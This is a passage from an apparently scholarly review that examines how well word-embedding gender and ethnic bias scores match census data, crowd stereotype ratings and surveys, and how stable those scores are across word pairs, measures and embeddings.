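Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American workers on Mechanical Turk whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. They asked about stereotypes because people agree more about stereotypes than about their own biases, and may be more comfortable discussing them. Ten workers judged each occupation, giving it a whole-number rating from 0 to 10. These ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he".

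The paper doesn't explain how it combined three possible answers into one rating. If the rating counted every worker who saw a stereotype of either kind, "nurse" and "mechanic" would both score high, although they lie at opposite ends of the projection. Garg and colleagues later used ratings from the same team as a scale running from one gender to the other, and the correlation of 0.51 makes sense only if the ratings are read that way. With only 11 possible ratings and ten judges per word, many occupations must have tied, which probably lowered the correlation somewhat.

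Both this figure and the correlation of 0.81 between the word2vec and GloVe embeddings come from the single pair "she" and "he", so neither is a test of the direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues built from ten pairs and used for DirectBias.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" also used a program to find pairs of words whose vector difference is nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". At least five of the ten judges rated 72 of the 150 resulting pairs as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 as stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". The same direction therefore reflects both definitions and stereotypes, so a high score is not in itself evidence of a stereotype.

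### Women's share of the workforce

Garg and colleagues compared their relative norm distances with the percentage of women in each occupation minus the percentage of men. Census categories are often narrower or broader than a single word, so the researchers matched categories to words by hand. For example, they counted chemical and electrical engineers as "engineer", and chemists as both "chemist" and "scientist".

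| Embedding and occupations | Number of occupations | r² | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News (word2vec), all occupations | 66 | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Google News (word2vec), professional occupations | 29 | 0.595 | 0.77 |
| Common Crawl web pages (GloVe) | 66 | 0.149 | 0.39 |
| Wikipedia and newswire (GloVe) | 66 | 0.105 | 0.32 |

Every row uses the same formula, but the share of variation it accounts for ranges from half with the Google News vectors to about a tenth with the Wikipedia vectors. Garg and colleagues present the two GloVe results as further validation, and both are statistically significant. But a researcher with only the Wikipedia vectors would conclude that the scores are only weakly related to the makeup of the workforce.

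The drop is consistent with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that Google News and a GloVe embedding of web pages ranked occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. If two sets of scores correlate at 0.81 and the first correlates with the census at 0.71, the second could correlate with the census at anything from about 0.16 to 0.99, so agreement between embeddings is a poor substitute for checking each one against the census.

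The Google News and GloVe vectors differ in both text and training method, so the table can't show which causes the difference in results. For the historical embeddings, Garg and colleagues also tested a set made from the same books with singular value decomposition (SVD) instead of skip-gram, so only the method differs. For 1990, r² was 0.123 with skip-gram and 0.284 with SVD. For 1920, it was slightly higher with skip-gram, so neither method always gives the higher r².

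The three modern embeddings also differ in the score they predict for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men. The expected score is −0.012 in Google News, almost exactly zero in Common Crawl, and slightly on the women's side (0.010) in the Wikipedia vectors. A researcher could therefore find a small bias against women, no bias, or a small bias in their favour, depending on which embedding they used.

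### Does a score mean the same thing in every decade?

For the historical embeddings, the r² between occupations' scores and women's share of those occupations ranges from 0.123 in 1990 to 0.287 in 1930, or an r of about 0.35 to 0.54. Garg and colleagues used census data that code every decade's occupations by the 1950 scheme, which makes the decades comparable. They also show that the occupations' average score rises with women's average share.

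They conclude from these results that a given score corresponds to roughly the same percentage of women in any decade. A single regression line for all the decades has an r² of 0.236, and allowing each decade its own starting level raises this only to 0.298. When they predicted each decade's scores from a line fitted to the other decades, the mean squared error for 1910 was only 2% higher than with a line fitted to 1910 itself.

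For 1990, however, it was 38% higher. The line fitted to the 1950 embedding gives a score of −0.03 to an occupation in which 88% of workers are women, while the 1990 line gives that score to one in which 45% are women. Most of this difference comes from the intercept, which was about 0.02 higher in 1990. Scores rise with women's share of an occupation in every decade, but converting a score into a percentage requires the line for that decade.

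### The workforce or the stereotype?

Garg and colleagues had census figures for 44 occupations in the Google News embedding, as well as crowd ratings from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Taken separately, the ratings account for 65.5% of the variation in the embedding scores and the census figures for 45.2%.

The ratings and the census figures are correlated (r² = 0.537), because people tend to see jobs done mostly by women as female, so they explain much of the same variation in the embedding scores. In a regression predicting those scores, adding the ratings to the census figures raises r² from 0.452 to 0.669, while adding the census figures to the ratings raises it only from 0.655 to 0.669. With both included, the ratings remain highly significant (P < 0.00001), but the census figures do not (P = 0.203).

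Among jobs with the same share of women, those that people see as more feminine tend to score as more female in the embedding. Scores differ much less between jobs that have the same stereotype but different shares of women. Garg and colleagues conclude that the scores are closer to human stereotypes than to actual employment.

A second test supports this. It used the census figures to predict the embedding scores and, separately, the crowd ratings, then compared the errors of the two predictions. If an occupation's score was more female than its workforce would suggest, its rating usually was too. The paper reports a correlation of 0.811 between the two sets of errors, but its regression tables imply 0.63 for the same 44 occupations. The published figure is almost identical to the plain correlation between scores and ratings, 0.809, so the two may have been confused. At 0.63, the ratings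 account for about 40% of the variation in embedding scores that the census figures leave unexplained, compared with 66% at 0.811. The conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

The comparison also favours the ratings, because the crowd workers judged the same words that the embedding contains. The census counts people in categories that only roughly match those words. It also covers American workers in 2015, while the Google News articles are older and cover other countries. A predictor measured with more error tends to look weaker in a joint regression, even if it matters just as much. With 44 occupations and two predictors that correlate at 0.73, a non-significant result can't show that employment has no effect of its own.

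Newer research has the same difficulty matching jobs to words. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), a study of language models, combines American labour statistics with a 2003 survey of occupational stereotypes. The survey rates "writer" and "author" separately, but the labour statistics put them in a single category, so both words have the same recorded share of women.

The occupations that fit the census worst show that something besides workforce shares and stereotypes affects the scores. "Nurse" and "housekeeper" are more female in Google News than their workforces would suggest, and "mechanic" and "carpenter" are more male, as stereotypes would predict. But "sailor", "judge" and "gardener" are also more female than expected, and "secretary" is more male, probably because newspapers often use the word for government ministers, such as the secretary of state.

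### Adjectives

The best-known historical findings of Garg and colleagues concern adjectives. Censuses have no data on adjectives, so they compared scores for 230 adjectives with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people judged how strongly each word was associated with women or men.

The match is much weaker than for occupations. The main text gives an r² of at least 0.095 for both surveys, but the appendix's regression tables give 0.095 for 1990 and 0.062 for the 1970s (r of about 0.31 and 0.25), even with word frequency as an additional predictor. With singular value decomposition, r² is higher, at 0.116 and 0.127.

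Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the scores capture these stereotypes "noisily". Averaging over many adjectives removes some of the noise, so a trend for a whole list can be more reliable than the score of any one word. Still, the claims about changing portrayals of women are based on adjectives, and the good results for occupations provide little evidence of how well the measure works for adjectives.

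### Ethnic shares and stereotypes

For ethnicity, Garg and colleagues repeated the census comparison with figures from 2010, comparing each minority only with White workers. They also used three surveys of Princeton University students, published in 1933, 1951 and 1969. Students chose the traits they thought applied to various groups, and a trait's score was the percentage of students who chose it. The list for Chinese people included "industrious", "superstitious" and "sly".

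| Scores compared with | Data points | r² | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share of occupations | 64 | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations | 64 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| Students' stereotypes of Chinese people | 35 | 0.146 | 0.38 |
| Change in those stereotypes, 1933 to 1969 | 12 | 0.472 | 0.69 |

The Asian result is only just significant (P = 0.041). One reason may be that the Asian share of workers varies little between occupations, and a correlation is usually lower when one of the quantities has a narrow range. In the paper's chart, Asian workers make up at most about a fifth of the Asian and White workers in a job, while Hispanic workers make up as much as two fifths of the Hispanic and White workers. The problems with surnames described earlier could also lower the Asian correlation.

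A control with random words would help in judging such a small figure, and *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) includes one. It compares the gender bias of themed word lists with statistics such as pay gaps across American states, and its four lists of random words never exceed an r² of 0.09. The Asian result is below that level. The designs are too different to use 0.09 as a cut-off, but it shows how well words with no relevant theme can fit such statistics.

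Census figures can't be used to test the zero point for ethnicity either, because equal numbers of Asian and White workers would be far outside the range of the data. Garg and colleagues leave the intercepts out of their main discussion because the intercepts are hard to interpret.

The 35 data points for Chinese stereotypes are not fully independent, since the same traits appear in more than one survey. Students in the surveys could also choose "industrious" for both Chinese people and Americans, but the embedding score measures only which group's names are closer to the word. A trait that people associate equally with two groups would therefore have a high survey score and a neutral embedding score.

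The result for changes over time partly avoids this problem, because any constant difference between the two scales cancels out. It is the strongest ethnic result, but it is based on only 12 traits, and a standard 95% confidence interval for its r runs from about 0.19 to 0.90. The regression's errors are also strongly skewed, which suggests that one or two traits lie far from the line. The evidence supports some relationship between changes in text and changes in the students' views, but the strength of that relationship is very uncertain.

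### Why 0.51 and 0.655 cannot rank the methods

The results of the two crowd comparisons are not directly comparable. Both teams used the Google News embedding and ratings from the same source, but the 0.51 for the projection is a Spearman correlation and the 0.655 for the relative norm distance is an r². Converting the r² to an r of 0.81 makes the gap look wider but does not make the comparison fair.

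The occupations differ too. Garg and colleagues used 44 single words that also had census figures, mostly familiar jobs such as "teacher" and "carpenter". Bolukbasi and colleagues used a longer list that includes "maestro", "socialite" and "protege". Common words have more reliable vectors, and crowd workers probably agree more about familiar jobs. The projection also used only one pair of group words, while the relative norm distance used 20 words for each gender.

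The choice of formula can explain very little of the gap. On the full list of occupations, the relative norm distance had a correlation of 0.998 with a projection onto the average difference between the groups. If that also holds for the 44 occupations, switching formulas could lower the correlation with the crowd ratings from 0.81 to no lower than about 0.77. Most of the drop to 0.51 would then have to come from the words, the ratings or the choice of statistic. A fair test would use the same occupations, group words and statistic for both formulas.

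The confusion of r² with r described earlier also makes such comparisons harder. Durrheim and colleagues cite an r of 0.50 that is actually an r² and measures agreement with employment, so it is not equivalent to the nearly identical 0.51 of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which measures agreement with stereotypes.

Joseph and Morgan use the gap between the gender and ethnic results to show that embeddings capture some kinds of belief better than others. Their r² values convert to correlations of 0.81 for gender and 0.38 for ethnicity, but the two results also differ in other ways. The gender result compares a modern news embedding with crowd workers' views of occupations, while the ethnic result compares adjectives in historical books with students' views of Chinese people over several decades. When gender is measured with adjectives in the historical embeddings, the survey results are no better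 than the ethnic result.

### Newer checks against labour statistics

*Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores put jobs on the correct side of neutral, which correlations don't show. It used differences of cosine similarities in a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words to place 143 occupations on men–women, White–Black and rich–poor scales, then combined the scales two at a time. Each pair of scales gave four groups, such as "White men", and an occupation counted as a match if the embedding and the 2022 American labour statistics put it in the same group.

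The hit rates were 57% for gender and race, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class. Charlesworth and colleagues report that none differs significantly from chance, but their test statistics correspond to a chance level of 50%, which is too high for a choice among four groups. If the labels were assigned at random in the same overall proportions, about 37%, 27% and 37% would match.

A stricter baseline gives every occupation the most common label. It would be right for 48% of occupations on gender and race, 33% on gender and class, and 53% on race and class. The embedding does better than this baseline on the two pairs that include gender, but not on race and class.

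Many of the errors were close to the dividing line. The embedding placed "judge", "analyst", "accountant" and "bartender" with White men, although 55–59% of the people in these jobs were women. Charlesworth and colleagues attribute such errors to the ambiguous make-up of the real workforce, and the hit rates rose to 69–70% for occupations with clear majorities on each scale. A misplaced dividing line would produce the same pattern. The embedding put 71% of all occupations on the men's side, compared with 58% in the labour statistics, so moving the line might correct some of the errors without changing the order of the occupations.

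Guilbeault and colleagues matched 685 occupations from their 2,986 categories to American labour statistics for 2019 and compared the averages. On a scale from −1 for entirely female to 1 for entirely male, the occupations averaged 0.08 in the labour statistics, which corresponds to 54% men, and 0 in Google News text. They also asked 2,500 people which gender they most associated with each of the 2,986 categories. On average, the text scores were 0.084 less male than people's answers.

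These results seem to contradict the male lean that Charlesworth and colleagues found, but the two teams used different texts, occupations and ways of setting zero. A gap of 0.08 is small enough that it could depend on how Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled their text scores, so their averages are less certain than their finding that text scores predict people's answers.

### What agreement with a census can show

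Census figures are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a job. If a measure ranked occupations in an order unrelated to who does them, there would be little reason to think it measured gender. Garg and colleagues call agreement with census figures a "positive control", but note that employment doesn't fully capture a group's associations even today.

A higher correlation with the census doesn't always mean a better measure of stereotypes. For the 44 occupations, the crowd's stereotype ratings correlated at 0.73 with the census figures. A perfect measure of those ratings would therefore also score 0.73, and a measure that scored 0.95 would match employment more closely than the stereotype. The relative norm distance scored 0.67, about what one would expect from a good but imperfect measure of the stereotype.

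A mismatch with the census is just as hard to interpret. It may reflect a stereotype, a word's second meaning (as with "secretary"), noise in the word vectors, or what writers choose to mention. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) finds only weak correlations in Wikipedia (at most 0.20) between women's share of an occupation and how often gender is mentioned with it. The text doesn't record the workforce directly, so researchers shouldn't expect vectors trained on it to match census figures closely.

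These limits matter most where researchers have no independent figures. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* projects occupations onto a gender direction partly because the Arab world has little census data on women's share of different jobs. The results describe how newspapers and Wikipedia associate jobs with gender, but a correlation found for English words and American workers can't show how accurately the Arabic results reflect Arab labour markets. Differences between embeddings are large even in English, and Arabic also has grammatical gender, which gives most occupations separate male and female forms. Even without a census, researchers could test the scores as a measure of stereotypes by surveying local readers on the same words.

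## A controlled comparison of five measures against survey answers

The tests by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues differ in too many ways to show which formula works better. Joseph and Morgan applied five published measures to the same words and checked them against the same survey answers. They also varied the embedding and the group words, which let them estimate how much each choice matters.

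### The survey

Joseph and Morgan studied *identities*, meaning words for kinds of people, such as "doctor", "thug" and "daughter". They chose nine sets of six related identities and added three at random ("principal", "scientist" and "coach"). Five sets each belong to an institution, such as medicine or the law. Three concern gender, age and race, and one consists of unflattering words such as "bully". Of these 57 identities, they left "police officer" out of the analysis because some embeddings have no vectors for two-word phrases.

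In the survey, 247 American workers on Mechanical Turk each rated four randomly chosen identities. Each identity received about 15 sets of ratings on 17 scales, or *dimensions*.

| Kind of dimension | Dimensions | What respondents rated |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Evaluation, potency, activity | Where the identity lies between opposites such as "bad, awful" and "good, nice" |
| Age and gender | Age, gender | Where it lies between young and old, or between "always male" and "always female" |
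| Race and ethnicity | White, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern, Black | What percentage of people with the identity belong to the group |
| Institutions | Family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education, religion | How strongly the identity brings the institution to mind |

Respondents thought that 47.3% of criminals and 42.4% of thugs were Black, the two highest figures for any identity.

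Some questions, such as what percentage of white people are White, confused people in pilot tests because the answer was part of the identity's definition. Joseph and Morgan therefore dropped the race question for five racial and ethnic identities, and the gender question for "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "guy" and "lady". They still asked the gender question for six family words, including "mother" and "brother".

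They repeated the analysis with three older datasets. The first, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, contains gender ratings of 287 occupations. The second covers the personality traits that people associate with 195 occupations and nationalities, and the third contains ratings of 654 identities on evaluation, potency and activity.

### The choices they varied

The twelve embeddings include the Google News vectors and several versions of GloVe. The others come from fastText, a later method based on word2vec, and from Numberbatch, which combines word vectors with a database of general knowledge. The vectors range in length from 50 to 300 numbers per word.

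For group words, Joseph and Morgan first tried the words on the survey's sliders, such as "powerless" and "powerful" for potency. For some dimensions they also extended that list with a thesaurus, and they used lists from earlier papers where available.

The five measures are Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection onto a principal component, Kozlowski and colleagues' averaged direction, Swinger and colleagues' difference of mean cosines, Garg and colleagues' relative norm distance, and Ethayarajh and colleagues' RIPA. RIPA differs from the averaged direction in both keeping the length of the target word's vector and using a principal component. Joseph and Morgan therefore added two hybrids that keep the vector's length, one using Garg and colleagues' direction and the other using Kozlowski and colleagues'.

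For each combination of dimension, embedding, group words and measure, the researchers calculated Pearson's r between the scores and the average survey answers, and treated it as the combination's accuracy. They then used a linear regression to estimate how much r changes, on average, when one of the four choices changes and the other three stay the same.

### What changed the correlation

Across all combinations and datasets, the average r was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.33). Joseph and Morgan write in their abstract that biases in embeddings "closely mirror survey data" on average. That is generous, since an r of 0.32 means one set of values accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. But the average includes many combinations that a careful researcher would avoid, such as those with very short vectors.

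The confidence interval is narrow because there are so many combinations, but they all reuse the same few lists of identities. For a single combination tested on 56 identities, an r of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.54.

Using another embedding instead of fastText vectors trained on web pages could lower r by as much as 0.35. The differences were smaller among embeddings with 300 numbers per word. Nine of the twelve embeddings each produced the highest correlation for at least one dimension.

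The choice of group words usually made little difference. For gender, however, using the survey's own words instead of "he" and "she" lowered r by about 0.5, a bigger loss than from choosing the worst embedding. The gender slider ran from "Always Male" to "Always Female", so the survey's words were presumably "male" and "female". That pair also did worst on stereotyped words among the ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested.

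The choice of measure made only a marginal difference. This was true even of using RIPA, which Joseph and Morgan consider among the most scientifically appealing measures. The only consistent pattern was a slight advantage for measures that adjust for all the related groups together, such as all five racial and ethnic groups.

The largest differences were between dimensions. Associations with institutions had the highest average correlations with the survey answers. Evaluation and potency correlated better than activity. Among the traits, the measures captured gender well but age and race poorly.

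### Why the formula made so little difference

Part of this result follows from algebra. For a dimension with two ends, such as gender, the measures of Kozlowski and colleagues and of Swinger and colleagues differ only by a constant factor when they use the same word pairs, so at most four of the five measures are distinct.

The relative norm distance is also nearly the same as the difference of mean cosines. The two correlated at 0.998 for Garg and colleagues' gender scores in Google News. With a correlation that high, if one measure had an r of 0.32 with the survey, the other's r would be within about 0.06 of that.

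The results for the principal component and RIPA are more informative, because both can mathematically differ greatly from the other measures. Joseph and Morgan found little average change for these measures too, so such large differences were probably uncommon with these word lists and embeddings.

The slight advantage of adjusting for several groups is harder to interpret. The projection measures needed a default group, which was family for institutions and White for race. Joseph and Morgan compared family itself with politics. The formulas of Kozlowski and colleagues and of Swinger and colleagues are equivalent for two groups, so any difference between their results on the same word pairs must come from how they handle more than two. The advantage may therefore reflect the imposed default rather than a weakness in projection.

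Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, describe a method that avoids this problem by projecting a word onto several directions at once. It subtracts one reference group's average vector from each other group's average, then uses regression to find the combination of these differences that best fits the word's vector. Each coefficient shows how the word relates to one group while controlling for the others, and the choice of reference group does not change the results. Because Joseph and Morgan's comparison did not include this method, their results can't show how well projection works for race when no group is the default.

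### Why gender did better than race

Joseph and Morgan found that dimensions had higher correlations when average survey answers varied more across identities. The correlation between this variance and a dimension's effect in the regression was 0.91. Kozlowski and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with a different set of words.

Variance matters because any measure contains errors, and errors do more damage when the true differences are small. Suppose that an embedding's score equals the average belief plus a random error. If the beliefs have variance V and the errors have variance E, the correlation between scores and beliefs is

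r = √(V / (V + E))

With an error variance of 4, r is 0.71 when the beliefs also have a variance of 4, but only 0.24 when they have a variance of 0.25, even though the embedding is equally precise in both cases. Survey errors have a similar effect, because an average of about 15 answers is uncertain, and that uncertainty hides small differences more easily than large ones.

Most of the 56 identities are jobs, relatives, political labels and stages of life. Few are strongly associated with one race, and respondents judged every identity they rated to be more than 20% White, the share each group would have if all five were equal. Joseph and Morgan accept that a list of heavily racialised identities with little connection to gender "might well reverse" the positions of race and gender. The poor result for race therefore applies to this list and doesn't establish that embeddings contain less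 information about race.

The survey also gave gender an advantage that race didn't have. After the exclusions, 50 single-word identities still had gender ratings, including the six family words. "Mother" and "father" are at opposite ends of the gender scale by definition, so they increase the variance and are easy for any measure to place. Race had no such words, because Joseph and Morgan had dropped the race question for words such as "Hispanic". "Daughter" is also among Garg and colleagues' group words for women, so when the researchers used that list, it would have helped to define the group it was scored against.

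The family words can't fully explain the good result on gender, because Joseph and Morgan report broadly consistent results across their four datasets, and the 287 identities in the one from Bolukbasi and colleagues are occupations. But none of the older datasets includes race, so the comparison between gender and race depends entirely on the new survey.

Poorly chosen group words are another possible reason. Joseph and Morgan's lists for race included the survey's own ethnic labels, some of which, such as "white" and "black", are ambiguous. *Anchoring race* (2026) compared several sets of group words for race in embeddings made from Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. Names from sub-Saharan Africa and Europe gave more stable directions than the other sets, and those directions correlated most strongly with human ratings. American names worked less consistently across the embeddings.

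This supports the idea that better words would improve the results for race, but it doesn't show by how much. In the human ratings, 26 people judged how strongly each name was associated with Africa or Europe. A direction could sort those names perfectly and still poorly predict the race people imagine when they read "thug" or "doctor".

### Do embeddings capture the beliefs that matter most?

Joseph and Morgan give the link with variance a social interpretation. They asked another 402 people 40 questions each about how identities go together. Some questions asked which of four identities a person such as a mother was most likely to also have, and others asked who was most likely to be seen with her. Respondents chose "all equally unlikely" 40.3% of the time. The researchers set those answers aside, leaving 9,597.

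Joseph and Morgan then estimated how much a difference on each of the seventeen dimensions affected people's choices. Respondents seldom gave the same person both an identity they considered good and one they considered bad, but they expected powerful people to be seen with less powerful ones. The dimensions that affected these choices most also tended to have the greatest variance in the first survey, and so the highest correlations with embeddings. Joseph and Morgan conclude that embeddings best capture the beliefs people rely on when they label others.

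The connection is plausible, but it is partly a result of the design, because both surveys used the same identities. If respondents see almost no difference between those identities in, say, the percentage who are Asian, they can hardly use that difference to choose between them. The choice of identities would then make race look both unimportant for labelling people and difficult to measure, and a different list could change both results.

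### Accuracy for individual beliefs

A correlation describes a whole list of words, but a researcher may want to know whether one word's score is right. Joseph and Morgan used rankings to test individual scores. To check the age score of "boy", for example, they listed the identities that respondents considered younger or older than a boy. They then calculated the percentage of these identities that the embedding placed on the same side of "boy" as respondents did.

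Two identities counted as different if their average ratings were further apart than the sum of the two standard errors, which measure the likely sampling error in each average. This threshold is fairly low. When the two standard errors are equal, the gap needs to be only 1.4 times its own standard error, compared with about 2 in a conventional significance test. Some errors attributed to the embedding may therefore be errors in the survey.

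| Survey data | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|
| New survey, seventeen dimensions | 74.9% |
| Gender of occupations (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | 82.1% |
| Evaluation, potency and activity | 72.0% |
| Personality traits | 71.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. The reported figures come from the best combination of embedding, group words and measure for each dimension, which Joseph and Morgan chose by its correlation with the same survey answers. Choosing and testing on the same data makes the results look better than they would on new words. A researcher without a survey also can't pick the best combination, so 74.9% is an optimistic estimate for ordinary use.

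Accuracy was much higher for extreme beliefs. In the new survey, the rankings were almost perfect for identities whose average rating on a dimension was far from the median for that dimension. Distance from the median was the only consistent predictor of accuracy across the four datasets. A word's frequency and its number of dictionary senses were not consistent predictors, although earlier studies give reasons to worry about both. A model that included these factors and the spread of respondents' answers explained only about 32% of the variation in accuracy in the new data.

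Almost any measure with random errors would do better at the extremes. If eleven identities are spaced one unit apart on a scale, the average distance to the others is 5.5 units for an identity at the end and 3 units for the one in the middle. An error large enough to reverse two neighbours would seldom move the end identity past most of the others. The higher accuracy at the extremes is therefore real, but it doesn't show that embeddings record extreme beliefs more precisely.

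On the Black dimension, the best measure ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly. It did worse on "liberal", although that word was similar in the other respects the researchers considered. They could not explain the difference.

Joseph and Morgan suggest that researchers may be safest studying only the most extreme results from embeddings. But they defined extreme beliefs by the survey answers, and a historian usually has only the embedding scores. A word can have an extreme score because people hold an extreme belief or because its vector contains a large error. A test of the suggestion would have to start with the words with the most extreme scores and check how often their survey answers are extreme too.

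Stoltz and colleagues also found that their method did well on extreme words. For each of five senses, they averaged the vectors of a few related words, such as "smell" and "nose", and subtracted the average for the other senses. They took 80 words that people had rated as most strongly connected with each sense and counted a word as correct if it scored in the top 30% of the embedding's 2 million words. Accuracy ranged from 84.5% for touch to 100% for hearing and smell. Because the test included only the most highly rated words, it doesn't measure how well the method would order words with weaker associations.

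### Does what is measured matter more than how?

Joseph and Morgan conclude that "*what* we measure is more important than *how* we measure it". Their evidence supports this on average for the choice of formula, but is less convincing for the other parts of the method. A poor choice of group words for gender lowered r by about 0.5, and a poor embedding lowered it by up to 0.35, while the average correlation was only 0.32.

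How much a choice seems to matter also depends on how much the options in the study differ. The dimensions range from gender, where identities differ widely, to ethnic categories where they hardly differ. But the measures are all closely related, and two are equivalent for gender. A study that compared very different measures on similar dimensions could have reached the opposite conclusion.

Differences between measures can also cancel out in the regression. Suppose one measure has an r of 0.7 for gender and 0.1 for race, while another has 0.5 for gender and 0.3 for race. Both average 0.4, so the regression would show no difference between them, even though the first is better for studying gender.

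Joseph and Morgan's results show such patterns for the other choices. The survey's words did badly only for gender, and Numberbatch was the only embedding with consistently high correlations for age. Joseph and Morgan don't report separate results for each measure on gender or on race. The study's public repository, *embedding impressions* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020), contains the code and individual survey answers, so other researchers could compare the measures on each.

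Similarly, Stoltz and colleagues expect principal components, averaged pair differences and differences between group averages to give similar results, despite some practical differences. They judge this from how the methods work and don't compare the three against survey answers. *Anchoring race* doesn't make that comparison either, since it concerns the choice of group words.

Joseph and Morgan's tests, like any based on correlations or rankings, can't show whether a measure gives neutral words a score of zero. The survey's gender slider had a midpoint labelled "Equally Male or Female", so researchers could check whether identities rated near that midpoint on average also score near zero. The formulas might differ more on that test than they did on correlation.

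### A debiased embedding and new identities

The choice of words can also affect whether debiasing appears to have worked. Joseph and Morgan tested the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had corrected for gender bias. The correlation between people's gender beliefs and the identities' positions on the gender direction was 0.05 (p = 0.84) for identities in Bolukbasi and colleagues' data and 0.4 (p < 0.05) for those in the new survey.

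Joseph and Morgan use this result to argue that evaluations of debiasing rely too heavily on gender and occupations. The general point is sound, since a correction that works on one list of words may fail on another, but the two correlations are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

The reported p-value of 0.84 doesn't fit a test on all 287 occupations, for which an r of 0.05 would have a p-value of about 0.40. It corresponds to a test on only about 18 words, for which the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.5. If the test did use so few words, the true correlation could be 0.4, and the two lists may not differ at all.

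The new identities also include six family words. Bolukbasi and colleagues designed their correction to leave words such as "father" gendered, so a correlation with beliefs about those words isn't a failure. Suppose the correction had left the family words at 1 or −1 and given the other 44 identities a score of exactly zero. If respondents gave the family words the same scores, and their ratings of the other 44 averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation would be about 0.6, even though no bias remained in those 44 words. Repeating the calculation without the family words would show how much of the correlation of 0.4 comes from bias that the correction was supposed to remove.

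## Tests of stability when word lists, training runs or measures change

Agreement with a survey shows how accurate scores are on average. Researchers also need to know whether a word's score stays similar after a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "she" and "he" with "woman" and "man" or retraining the embedding. A score that switches sign after such a change is hard to interpret, though even a stable score can be wrong.

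### Changing the gender pair

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, using one pair at a time. With a single pair, the projection and the word association score are equal, so they treated them as one measure and compared it with RIPA and a neighbourhood measure.

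*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the *neighbourhood measure*, which scores a target word by its 100 nearest neighbours among words that are not gendered by definition, rather than by its own projection. Each neighbour counts as female or male according to its projection onto the gender pair. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, a word with 60 female and 40 male neighbours scores (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2.

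Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether a word's bias score kept the same sign. They measured this with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| What the labels compare | Projection or word association score | RIPA | Neighbourhood measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten gender pairs with one another | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
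| A pair and its capitalised form ("She"–"He") | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| An occupation and its plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| An occupation and its capitalised form | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| An occupation and its form in all capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Scores and the true gender of animal words | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Scores and the stereotyped gender of traits | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned toward the same gender on all ten word pairs with the projection or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did with the neighbourhood measure. RIPA placed "surgeon" on the male side with "she" and "he" but on the female side with "woman" and "man". With "she" and "he", the projection placed "surgeon" on the male side and "surgeons" on the female side.

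No measure was the most stable in every test. The neighbourhood measure was the least stable when the word pair changed but the most stable when the form of the occupation word changed, probably because "surgeon" and "surgeons" share many neighbours.

The animal words, such as "hen" and "rooster", have a known gender, so they are a fair test of accuracy. A kappa of 0.42 on this balanced list means the projection got about 71% right. The traits come from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of qualities that Americans considered desirable in women or men. Its female traits include "loyal" and "gullible", which news writers may not associate with women. The low scores on traits are therefore weaker evidence against the measures.

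The choice of word pair mattered more than the choice between the projection and RIPA. When both measures used the same pair, their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.45 or less for labels from different pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues had given "man"–"woman" and "king"–"queen" as an example of pairs that RIPA should treat alike. Switching from one to the other reversed the direction of bias for 91 occupations, or 28%.

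Labels exaggerate instability for words near zero, where a tiny change reverses the sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how often changing the pair moved a score by more than one standard deviation of the scores of some 48,000 common words. This happened in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the measure, whereas two unrelated scores from a normal distribution would differ that much only 48% of the time. The reason may be that occupations vary more than other words, or that some pairs shift the whole list towards one gender. A shift of the whole list would leave the ranking intact, but Zhang and colleagues don't report rank correlations.

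### What averaging does to the instability

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the relative norm distance, but with one pair of unit vectors it would have produced exactly the same kappas as those in the first column of the table. The offset is zero in that case, so the relative norm distance always has the same sign as the projection.

Garg and colleagues used 20 words for each gender, however, and averaging over them should have a large effect. In Google News, the difference vectors of the ten word pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another. Suppose every two difference vectors have this cosine, all have the same length, and occupations vary equally in every direction. Scores from two single pairs would then correlate at 0.5, and their signs would agree for two-thirds of the occupations, a kappa of 0.33. The observed kappa of 0.45 is somewhat higher.

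If a researcher instead averages ten pairs and compares the result with the average of ten other pairs, the cosine between the two directions is

0.5 / [(1 + 9 × 0.5)/10] = 0.91

The signs would then agree for about 86% of occupations. With 20 pairs on each side, the cosine would be 0.95 and the signs would agree for about 90%. Real pairs are less regular than this, but the calculation shows how single pairs can be unreliable while long lists give similar results, as Joseph and Morgan reported.

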